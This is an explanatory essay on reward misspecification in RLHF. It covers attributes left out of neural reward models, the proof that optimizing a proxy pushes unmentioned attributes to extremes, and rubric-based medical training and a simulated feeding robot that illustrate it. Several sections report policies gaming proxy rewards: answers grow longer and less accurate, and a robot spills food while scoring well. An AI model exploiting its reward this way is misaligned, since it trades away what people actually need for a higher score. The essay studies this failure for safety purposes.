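# What it means for a neural reward model to omit an attribute

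## Reward models, attributes and three ways to leave something out

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement, and returns a single number. Developers use this number to train a second system, the policy, which gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores highly. They use reward models because people struggle to write down what makes an answer good but can usually say which of two answers they prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one of several stages in training today's language models.

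The score is a proxy: training optimizes it in place of what people want. What people want usually has several parts, called attributes here, such as whether a medical answer gives the right dose or whether food stays on a spoon that a robot is carrying. A common worry in AI safety is that if the score leaves out an attribute, optimization will sacrifice it to improve the ones the score includes. "Leaves out" has an obvious meaning when the score is written as a formula, but it has at least three when the score comes from a neural network that reads text, and an investigator would need different evidence for each.

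### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with an annotator reading a prompt and two answers and picking the better one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, these comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Each label records only which answer won, not the reason, so the labels don't include any attributes.

Engineers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. They take its internal activity at the last token of the text, a long list of numbers written h below, and add a small linear layer, the reward head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

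P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. Answer A gives the right dose and scores 2.0, and answer B gives twice the right dose and scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which widens the gap if the annotator picked A and narrows it, by much more, if the annotator picked B. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

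Robotics researchers apply the same formula to whole trajectories by adding up the score over the time steps. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) do this for simulated assistive robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the average score goes up. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point. In Lambert's notation the quantity to maximize is the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The policy that maximizes it exactly has a simple form:

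new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this factor a tilt. Suppose the starting policy gives the right dose four times as often as the doubled one, in answers that are otherwise alike, and β is 0.5. If the right dose scores 1.5 higher, the tilt multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(1.5/0.5), about 20, and they rise from 4 to 1 to about 80 to 1. If the two answers score the same, the factor is exp(0) = 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A tie therefore removes any pressure to keep doses right, but doesn't by itself make them worse. They can still get worse if wrong doses tend to come with something else that raises the score. Real training only approximates this optimum.

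### Scores with slots and scores without

The classic argument about incomplete scores comes from a setting where the designer lists the attributes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person gives the machine a function of only J of them, with J smaller than L, and the rest are "unmentioned attributes". An attribute is omitted in this setting when it is not an input to the function. If dose accuracy is omitted, anyone can see this by reading the function's definition, and no amount of optimization will make the function depend on it.

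Robot learning long worked in much the same way. Engineers wrote the features by hand, and the robot learned how much weight to give each one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where no feature on the list can explain a person's correction. One remedy was to learn a reward over the raw state instead. The paper proposes having the person teach the robot the missing feature, which the robot then adds to its list.

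Scores with named slots are also used for language models today, where they are called rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a second language model checks which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against medical rubrics, using a checker that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges are language models too, and the team ran each configuration only once, but the gap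 is large and all three judges agreed on its direction.

A standard reward model has no list of attributes. Its input is a string of tokens. Whether a dose is right depends on a relation between several of them (the drug, the child's weight, the number of milligrams), and no line of the code determines whether that relation is included. Researchers can still describe the trained network in terms of attributes. In its theoretical analysis, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assigns each attribute of an answer the value +1 or −1 and writes the learned score as a polynomial, with a coefficient for each attribute and one for each pair. The polynomial is an outside observer's description of the network, so a zero coefficient has to be discovered by experiment, and it may have more than one cause.

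### The three cases

Let s be the outcome, meaning everything that matters about the situation: the question, the answer and the child who will take the medicine. Let o(s) be the input, the part of s that reaches the reward model. The network turns o(s) into internal activity h, and the reward head turns h into the score r. Let a(s) be 1 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong. Information flows from s to o(s) to h to r, and can be lost along the way.

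**Absent from the input.** Two outcomes s and s′ differ in the attribute, a(s) ≠ a(s′), but give the model the same input, o(s) = o(s′). Suppose the correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram and the answer recommends 240 mg. That is right for a child of 24 kg but double the correct dose for a child of 12 kg. If the parent never mentioned the weight, the text is the same in both cases, and so are h and r, whatever the network's size or training. Training can at best teach the network to use clues. For example, a parent who mentions school is probably asking about a heavier child, and the score can reflect that. Absence is therefore a matter of degree, and a correlated clue may make it hard to detect on ordinary data.

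To establish this case, an investigator needs only to know what the input contains and to show one such pair, without examining the network's internals. Tien and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which some features of the state determine the true reward but never reach the learner, and they treat the choice of what to include in the input as an ordinary design decision.

**Represented but unused.** This time the parent does state the weight. The right and wrong answers produce different internal activity, and a probe, a small classifier trained on h, can tell them apart, but r is the same for both. With a linear reward head, this happens exactly when the difference between the two patterns of activity, multiplied by the head's weights and added up, is zero. For example, if h held two numbers, one for clarity and one for dose error, and the head gave them weights 1 and 0, the error could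 be read from h but would not affect r. An attribute can also be represented in an earlier layer and lost before the last one.

Establishing this case requires two observations. The probe must work on answers it was not trained on, and an intervention, a deliberate change to the text or to the internal activity, must leave the score unchanged. A successful probe alone doesn't show whether the score depends on the attribute. An unchanged score alone could mean that the network never computed whether the dose was right, even though the text gave both the weight and the milligrams. That possibility falls outside the three cases. It has the same effect on the score as absence, but more training or a larger network might fix it, while neither would help if the weight were missing from the text. Examining the network's components without intervening is not a safe substitute. *reward-lens* (2026),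 a software library for examining reward models, reports that in two production reward models a linear breakdown of the score failed to predict which components mattered causally.

In this example of an **inconsistently used** attribute, a wrong dose lowers the answer's score by 1.5 points in a sentence and by nothing in a table. The score response is the change in r when one attribute changes and the rest stay fixed. In the polynomial description, let C be +1 for a right dose and −1 for a wrong one, and let T be +1 for a table and −1 for prose. The dose terms are αC + γCT, so correcting the dose raises the score by 2(α + γT). With α = 0.375 and γ = −0.375, this is 1.5 in prose and 0 in a table. If γ were more negative, a wrong dose would score higher than a right one in tables.

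*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines the score response as a causal effect. Comparing the average scores of right-dose and wrong-dose answers doesn't isolate this effect, because the two groups can differ in other ways. If wrong-dose answers also contain more typos, a reward model that is insensitive to doses can still show a large difference. The paper's method uses a language model to rewrite each answer, aiming to change only the attribute. Because the rewriter also tidies up other things, it then rewrites the result to restore the original attribute. The method compares the two rewritten versions so that the tidying cancels out.

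The result is an average, which can hide differences between contexts. Score responses of 1.5 in prose and 0 in tables average 0.75 over an even mix, which looks like a moderate, steady penalty. Responses of +1 and −1 average to zero, which looks as if the model doesn't use the attribute at all. Reber and colleagues estimate the effect separately for answers that originally have the attribute and answers that originally lack it, and find that the two effects can differ substantially. To establish inconsistent use, an investigator has to measure the score response separately in each context and show a difference larger than the noise from imperfect rewrites. The investigator also has to judge which contexts ought to be irrelevant, because some variation is unobjectionable, such as a penalty that grows with the danger of the overdose.

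The invented scores below put the cases side by side, together with a reward model that penalizes wrong doses everywhere but too lightly.

| Reward model | Right dose, prose | Wrong dose, prose | Right dose, table | Wrong dose, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's weight absent from the input | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Error represented but unused | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Error penalized only in prose | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
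| Error penalized too lightly | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The top two rows are identical, so scores alone cannot show whether a reward model lacks the information or has it but gives it no weight. Telling the two apart requires examining the input and the internal activity. The difference matters in practice because a new reward head could in principle repair the second model but not the first.

### Omission and misweighting

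The last row of the table shows misweighting, where the attribute affects the score, but by less (or, in other cases, more) than people would want. Omission, where the weight is zero, has a different effect from a small weight. Suppose the policy can make its answers warmer in tone only by taking less care over the dose. If a wrong dose lowers the score by 0.3 points, the change raises the total score when warmth adds 0.5 points, but not when it adds 0.2. If a wrong dose doesn't lower the score, the change raises the total however little warmth adds.

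Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, offer the best-known classification of faulty scores. They built nine proxies in four simulated environments (traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game), trained agents on each and checked whether the true reward fell. Their classes are:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy and the true reward contain the same desiderata but differ on their relative importance, as when a traffic score penalizes lane changes too little.
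- *Ontological*: the two use different desiderata to capture the same concept, as when average speed stands in for commuting time.
- *Scope*: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or time, as when a city monitors congestion only on its highways and so pushes it onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues' classification of misspecified rewards has no separate class for omission. In their COVID example, the true reward has health, economic and political terms, and one proxy drops the political cost. They classify this proxy as ontological, although nothing replaces the missing term. The larger agents trained on it imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it had a political cost that the proxy did not include. The scope class comes close to absence from the input, since the traffic proxy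 in that class does not measure what happens on local streets.

By their count, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope proxy. This fits the idea that a small penalty protects better than none, but I would not claim more from nine hand-picked cases. The misweighted group is also less reassuring than the count suggests, because when the team trained longer on an Atari proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward eventually declined too. All nine proxies are hand-written formulas, so none shows what a learned network does with an attribute.

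Real cases often mix the two faults. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% went to criteria that check correctness or forbid unwanted content. Factual accuracy was therefore a small part of the overall score, and individual prompts may have had no criterion for it. A reward model can also do harm without omitting an attribute. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* writes the learned reward as α times true acceptability plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, and gives an example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

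A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), sorts failures by what the policy exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator itself or the environment around it. It attributes these failures to compression, in which a reward model maps different behaviours to the same score, so a fabricated proof may score as high as a valid one. This explanation fits both of the top two rows of the table and does not distinguish between them.

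The distinction matters because the classic argument is about strict omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, under stated conditions, that optimizing a score with missing attributes eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Their proof relies on the score not changing at all when a missing attribute gets worse. A reward model that cannot register the child's weight has this property for some pairs of outcomes. A model that encodes the error without scoring it has the property only as long as the error has no effect on the score, including in the unusual answers that optimization finds. A model that penalizes the error in prose but not in tables has the property only for tables.

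## A score written over a list of attributes

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a short, informal version of the classic argument. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

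The word "often" doesn't specify when the claim holds. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the claim is not obviously true. It probably holds when optimization pushes the listed variables to unusual values, but it may fail when they only need to reach ordinary ones. For example, an assistant that has to write the shortest possible summary has a reason to drop every caveat, while one that only has to stay under 300 words may not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives exact conditions under which the claim holds.

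### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent the L attributes a person cares about as numbers, s₁ to s_L. The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. A second function, C(s), also rises with every attribute and represents shared resources, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Both functions are continuous. Each attribute i cannot fall below a lower bound, bᵢ.

The person acts only through a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent. The robot receives a proxy that rises with each of the J listed attributes and does not depend on the rest. It changes the world gradually, staying within the limits, and its proxy score approaches the highest value achievable in any possible state. These are the only assumptions about how the robot works, so the results apply to any optimization algorithm that satisfies them.

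In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents the user's limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

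Designers may omit an attribute from a reward function for reasons other than forgetting it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts, which economists have long regarded as unavoidably incomplete. People who draft a contract cannot foresee every situation, save effort by not covering some that they do foresee, and leave out terms that no court could verify. They may also leave a gap because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. All these reasons have close equivalents in the design of reward functions.

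### The swap argument

Theorem 1 covers the case where the state settles at a final point s*. At s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound.

The proof shows that anything else leads to a contradiction. Suppose the recommender has settled with diversity still above its lower bound. Lower diversity by a small amount ε and consider what follows:

1. The proxy ignores diversity, so the proxy score stays the same.
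2. C rises with diversity, so lowering diversity frees resources. Since C is continuous, there is room to raise revenue by some amount δ greater than zero.
3. The proxy rises with revenue, so the proxy score goes up.

The new state is possible and scores higher than s*, the state where the robot settles. But the robot's score approaches the highest possible value, so no possible state can score higher than s*. This contradiction means that diversity must be at its lower bound in s*.

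Suppose all four attributes equal 5, so that their squares add up to exactly 100. The proxy is 10 and utility is 20. Cutting diversity from 5 to 4 frees 9 units of resource, enough to raise revenue from 5 to √34, or about 5.83. The proxy rises to 10.83 and utility falls to 19.83. The robot can repeat the swap until diversity reaches its bound.

Every step of the argument is necessary. If diversity and revenue did not compete, lowering diversity would not allow more revenue. If the proxy gave diversity even a small weight, some swaps would no longer raise its score. With a weight of 0.1 on both diversity and well-being, against 1 on revenue and engagement, the state that maximizes the proxy has diversity and well-being at about 0.70 instead of the extreme value of 0. Utility rises from 14.1 to about 15.5, still well short of 20.

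### From extreme values to harm

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", as a simpler example shows. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and limited resources keep that sum from exceeding 10. A robot that optimizes only the first attribute will push the second to its lower bound, say −1,000, and the first to 1,010. An attribute that the person cares about has gone to an extreme, but utility is still 10, the maximum, because each unit lost from the second attribute allowed a one-unit gain in the first.

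The result also depends on the starting point. If the recommender began with diversity at 10 and every other attribute at 0, utility would be 10, and optimizing revenue and engagement would raise it to 14.1.

Swaps cause harm only if they get worse as they go on. A run that starts with low revenue and engagement shows that the recommender's swaps do. The run uses invented starting values, and it treats the two listed attributes alike and the two unmentioned ones alike.

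| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the person | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises to 20 and then falls below where it started. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.14 and utility falls by 1.86. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises early, levels off and then falls quickly. They find an eventual loss of utility whichever two attributes the designers list.

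Theorem 2 gives general conditions for harm. In plain words, they are:

- **Compactness.** For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
- **A low enough bound.** At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

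Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level, however low, if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The proof uses the swap again, this time starting from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states whose utility is at least the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. Lowering an unmentioned attribute there, which the low bound allows, frees resources to raise a listed one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set. Since the robot's proxy score approaches the highest possible value, it eventually passes the best score in the set, and utility is then below the chosen level.

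Compactness is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which the robot maximizes the proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The world with a one-for-one trade fails the condition because it has an endless series of equally good states, such as (10, 0), (110, −100) and (1,010, −1,000).

The recommender example doesn't quite fit Theorem 2, though the paper presents it as an instance. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so a diversity of −5 uses as much resource as a diversity of 5. Once diversity reaches 0, lowering it further frees no more resource, and the robot stops there even if the lower bound is −100. The loss in the example, from a possible 20 to 14.1, is real but bounded.

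Replacing each square with a power of two repairs it. The sum of 2 raised to each of the four attributes can then be at most 128. The best utility is again 20, with each attribute at 5. Revenue and engagement can now never reach 6 each, but the robot can always raise them a little more by lowering diversity and well-being. With a lower bound of −10 on both diversity and well-being, utility ends at about −8. With a lower bound of −100, it ends at about −188.

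The repaired example also shows how strong an optimizer the theorem assumes. Taking diversity and well-being from −10 to −100 raises the proxy by less than 0.0001 and lowers the person's utility by 180. A robot that optimizes without limit will make that change, but one that stops when gains become negligible, or that is penalized for moving away from its starting point, may not. The size of the harm also depends on how bad an attribute can get. A share of correct doses cannot fall below zero, so the loss from that attribute is limited, though it may still be terrible.

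### Holding attributes fixed and revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies and then combine them, also assuming that utility has diminishing returns and that resource costs do not. The start of the run above, where revenue and engagement are at 1 and diversity and well-being are at 7, is a convenient test for each remedy.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the robot from changing unmentioned attributes. If the proxy matches the person's utility on the listed attributes, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In the example, this prevents both harm and progress. Diversity and well-being, each fixed at 7, use up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement are already as high as the other 2 allow. The robot also needs to know which attributes it must leave unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this is hard when the set of unmentioned attributes is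 large and unknown.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals the person checks the state and either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could destroy much diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before the next check, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore also depends on the robot being efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as the listed ones benefit.

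With such a robot, the person should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource used. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Revenue plus engagement is the right proxy at the start, even though it omits the other two attributes the person cares about. It stops being right when all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. Stopping the robot there gives the person the maximum utility of 20, but a person who checks too rarely, or whose robot moves too fast, will stop it too late.

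Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state in general. At each check, the person lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. In the example, the robot first trades diversity against revenue until both are at 5, and then well-being against engagement, which brings utility to 20. Leaving an attribute out of the proxy is safe here only because the person is still watching it. The person must therefore be able to observe all four attributes, and must also know how much each matters at the moment.

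In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell instead proposes building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. He argues that this uncertainty would make them defer more to people.

### Rubrics as lists

Developers who train language models against rubrics still write lists. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways of turning a rubric into a score. In explicit aggregation, the model that checks the answer, called the judge, gives a verdict on each criterion, and the score is a weighted share:

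score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and all the criteria and returns one overall score.

Explicit aggregation can produce omission in nearly the original sense. Suppose a rubric for the question about the child's medicine asks whether the answer names the drug, mentions side effects and recommends calling a doctor. Doubling the dose changes none of these verdicts, so it doesn't change the score. The judge may well detect the error, since it reads the whole answer, but no criterion covers it. Under the grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the judge gives an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion but no overall mark. The omission is strict only if the missing attribute has no effect on the other verdicts, and a judge that detects a wrong dose might grade the other criteria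 more harshly.

Since the policy trains on thousands of prompts, an attribute missing from one rubric may appear in others. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted criteria into broad dimensions, which for chat were instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. They found that each prompt's rubric covers only two to five dimensions.

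Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment also suggests that the gaps matter. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria that reward an answer for containing something to meeting 42.5%. Criteria that directly check correctness carried 3.6% of the weight, and the share met rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%. Yet judges working without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as less accurate overall. A loss of accuracy mainly where no criterion checked for it would explain this pattern. But the two results come from different judging methods, and the team describes its evidence about causes as correlational.

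*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this more directly. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the rubric score. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about 1 point, which gives an idea of the noise. Patients care whether they are sent for an unwarranted, high-risk medical test, but recommending one moved the score by 0.3 points, or about zero, because no criterion penalized it.

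Two other edits point to a different fault. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3. The paper attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets points for easy criteria make up for missing a crucial one. It disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' view that incomplete rubrics explain why trained models give worse answers.

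To test their explanation, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medical prompts, with three runs per method. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The grader for both was a language model from a different family than the judge used in training.

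| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
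| As above, merged into a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

A judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for faults that the rubric doesn't mention. In the row for this method, appropriateness ended 10.7 points higher than under the weighted sum, which recovers about 38% of the loss. The judge's general judgment therefore fills at most part of the gap left by the rubric, and probably less than this figure suggests. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points without inviting the judge to consider anything new, so most of the overall score's benefit may come from preventing high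 scores on easy criteria from making up for low scores on important ones.

The paper attributes the remaining loss in appropriateness to its method still adding up scores across groups, so that extra material still raises the total. But merging everything into one group leaves nothing to add up, and appropriateness still ended 17 points below the untrained model. Something else must also be involved, plausibly attributes that no criterion covers. The failure clauses are meant to cover some of these. Each names a condition that voids its group, such as delaying urgent care. With the clauses in place, adding a needless test to an answer lowered its score by 5.8 points, instead of leaving it unchanged. After training, however, the clauses improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

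The damage also differed by subject. In one comparison, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper offers no settled explanation for the improvement in writing. An incomplete list doesn't always make answers worse, at least over a few hundred training steps.

Xia and colleagues tried to cover what the rubric missed by adding a score from outside it. They trained the same small model on chat prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers. With the rubric alone, the model scored 67.4, averaged over the last third of training. Giving each dimension equal influence, without adding any criteria, raised this to 72.5, so part of the shortfall came from how the dimensions were weighted. Adding the score of an ordinary reward model, which has no list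 of criteria, to the original rubric score gave 78.1. A refined version, which first subtracted the part of the reward model's score that the rubric already predicted, reached 79.6.

One would expect these gains if the reward model responded to attributes missing from the rubrics. But the reward model alone reached 77.1, and Arena-Hard measures general preference, which is close to what such models learn to predict. The experiment doesn't show which attributes the rubrics lacked, or whether the reward model leaves out others.

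Other recent methods change the list during training, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) documents the same pattern as in the recommender example. Under standard rubric training, an independent measure of quality rises and then falls while the rubric score keeps improving. To counter this, the method scores each training step on a random subset of the criteria. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on a fixed template, but it cannot add an attribute that was never on the list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors, which can help with a missing attribute only if the revision process can detect that the attribute is getting worse.

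## A feeding robot whose reward network could not see the food

A neural reward model has no list of attributes to revise, but its developers still choose its input. Tien and colleagues tested what happens when the input omits something the preference labels depend on. Their robot had to feed a person. The labels depended on what happened to the food, but the reward network received no information about the food.

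### The experiment

The task comes from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a physics simulator of robots that care for people. A robot arm has to bring a spoonful of small spheres, which stand for food, to a person's mouth without spilling. The true reward, a formula in the simulator's code, rises as the spoon nears the mouth and as food enters it. It falls when food lands on the floor or on the person, when food enters the mouth too fast, and when the robot moves fast or presses against the person.

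The reward network is small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Its full input at each time step is 40 numbers, including the robot's joint angles, its latest action, the spoon's angle and the distance from spoon to mouth in each direction. Four of the numbers describe the food: how many pieces are in the mouth, how many are on the floor, how many hit the person, and how fast food enters the mouth. Tien and colleagues also trained the network on a partial input without the food. This restriction is realistic because Erickson and colleagues chose the simulator's standard observations to match what a real robot could measure, and those observations do not include the food.

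The team trained an expert policy on the true reward, then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always, to produce trajectories of varying quality. In each pair of trajectories, they labeled the one with the higher true reward as preferred, without involving any people. The study's largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories. After training the network, the team used its score to train a policy for a million time steps, then measured the policy's performance by the true reward.

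| Reward used to train the policy | Does the reward depend on the food? | Average true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the full input | Yes | 126.1 | 0.973 |
| Learned from the partial input | No | −120.8 | 0.040 |
| True reward, with a policy that received the partial input | Yes | 128.9 | 0.990 |

When the reward network's input left out the food, the robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but the food fell off on the way.

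The run failed because its reward did not depend on the food. The policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, although its observations lacked the food too, so the task was possible without that information and the training algorithm was strong enough. During training, this policy's reward fell whenever it spilled, so it learned which movements spill and avoided them. A policy can therefore act well without information about the food, as long as the reward that trains it depends on the food.

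The success rate of 0.973 is less certain than the other two. Elsewhere in the same study, a network with the full input and the largest dataset led to a success rate of only 0.603, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far above 0.040. The simulator's standard observations also lack the spoon's previous position and the robot's total force on the person, both of which affect the true reward. If the partial input left these out too, the missing food information may not account for the whole gap.

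Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the true one, using a distance called EPIC. An EPIC distance of 0 means that two rewards are equivalent, and about 0.71 means that they are uncorrelated. On behavior like that in the training data, the distance was 0.165 for the reward learned from the full input and 0.684 for the one learned from the partial input. The damage from hiding the food could therefore be measured before any policy was trained, unlike the damage from the other faults the study examined. But this measurement requires the true reward, which developers who need to learn a reward don't have.

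### What the network scored instead

To see what the network had learned, the team used saliency maps, which show how much the score changes when each input changes slightly at each time step. The network trained on the partial input gave more weight to one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, one joint angle, and two components of the action. The paper describes the joint and action variables as irrelevant to the true reward, although its own formula includes a penalty on the size of the action.

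Tien and colleagues attribute the extra weights to the missing information. But they note that the network that received the full input put a similar weight on the distance component, so hiding the food cannot be the only cause of that weight.

Statisticians have a formula for this kind of effect. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls it Cochran's formula, and economists know it as omitted-variable bias. Suppose an outcome depends on several variables and an analyst fits a linear model that leaves one out. Then

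fitted weight of an included variable = its true weight + γ × δ

where γ is the weight of the omitted variable, and δ is the amount by which the omitted variable tends to change in the data when the included one rises by one unit and the other included variables stay fixed.

Suppose a trajectory's true reward is closeness to the mouth plus 3 times the food kept on the spoon, and a certain joint angle has no effect. The expert policy gets close and keeps the food, while random movements do neither, so closeness and food go together in the data. Say that food kept rises by 0.5 with each unit of closeness and, by coincidence, by 0.2 with each unit of the joint angle. A model without the food then learns

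score = closeness + 3 × (0.5 × closeness + 0.2 × joint angle) = 2.5 × closeness + 0.6 × joint angle

The score gives closeness two and a half times its true weight and also gives weight to the angle of an irrelevant joint. Among linear scores that omit the food, it best predicts the true reward on the training data, because closeness and the joint angle are clues to the food.

The clues fail once a policy finds behavior in which closeness and food no longer go together. Suppose a hastier motion gains one unit of closeness and loses one unit of food. The true reward falls by 2, but the learned score rises by 2.5. If a designer had written the true formula by hand and forgotten the food, the score would have risen by only 1. In this example, learning the reward from data overrates the harmful motion more than leaving food out of a handwritten formula would.

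"Omitted variable" has two meanings. In statistics, leaving out a variable distorts the weights of the remaining variables during fitting. In a linear model, this requires the omitted variable to be correlated with an included one. In the classic argument, optimization pushes the omitted variable itself to an extreme, which requires a trade-off between that variable and something in the score. Either effect can occur without the other. Both occurred with the feeding robot, since the network overweighted other variables and the policy spilled the food. The results don't show, however, whether spilling helped the robot score higher or had no effect on its score.

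Omitted-variable bias can also protect the missing attribute. If food kept rises by 0.8 when the spoon is level, the formula gives levelness a weight of 2.4, even though nobody values a level spoon for its own sake. A policy that tips the food out then loses points. The partial input included the spoon's angle, and the policy trained on the true reward kept the food on the spoon with the same observations. A better reward could therefore plausibly have come from the partial input, so leaving out the food made the failure possible but probably not inevitable.

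The formula is exact only for linear regression, and the Bradley-Terry model is logistic. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) describes a consequence long known to medical statisticians. In a randomized trial, omitting a relevant variable does not bias a linear model's estimate of the treatment effect, but it does bias a logistic model's estimate, even though randomization makes the treatment independent of that variable.

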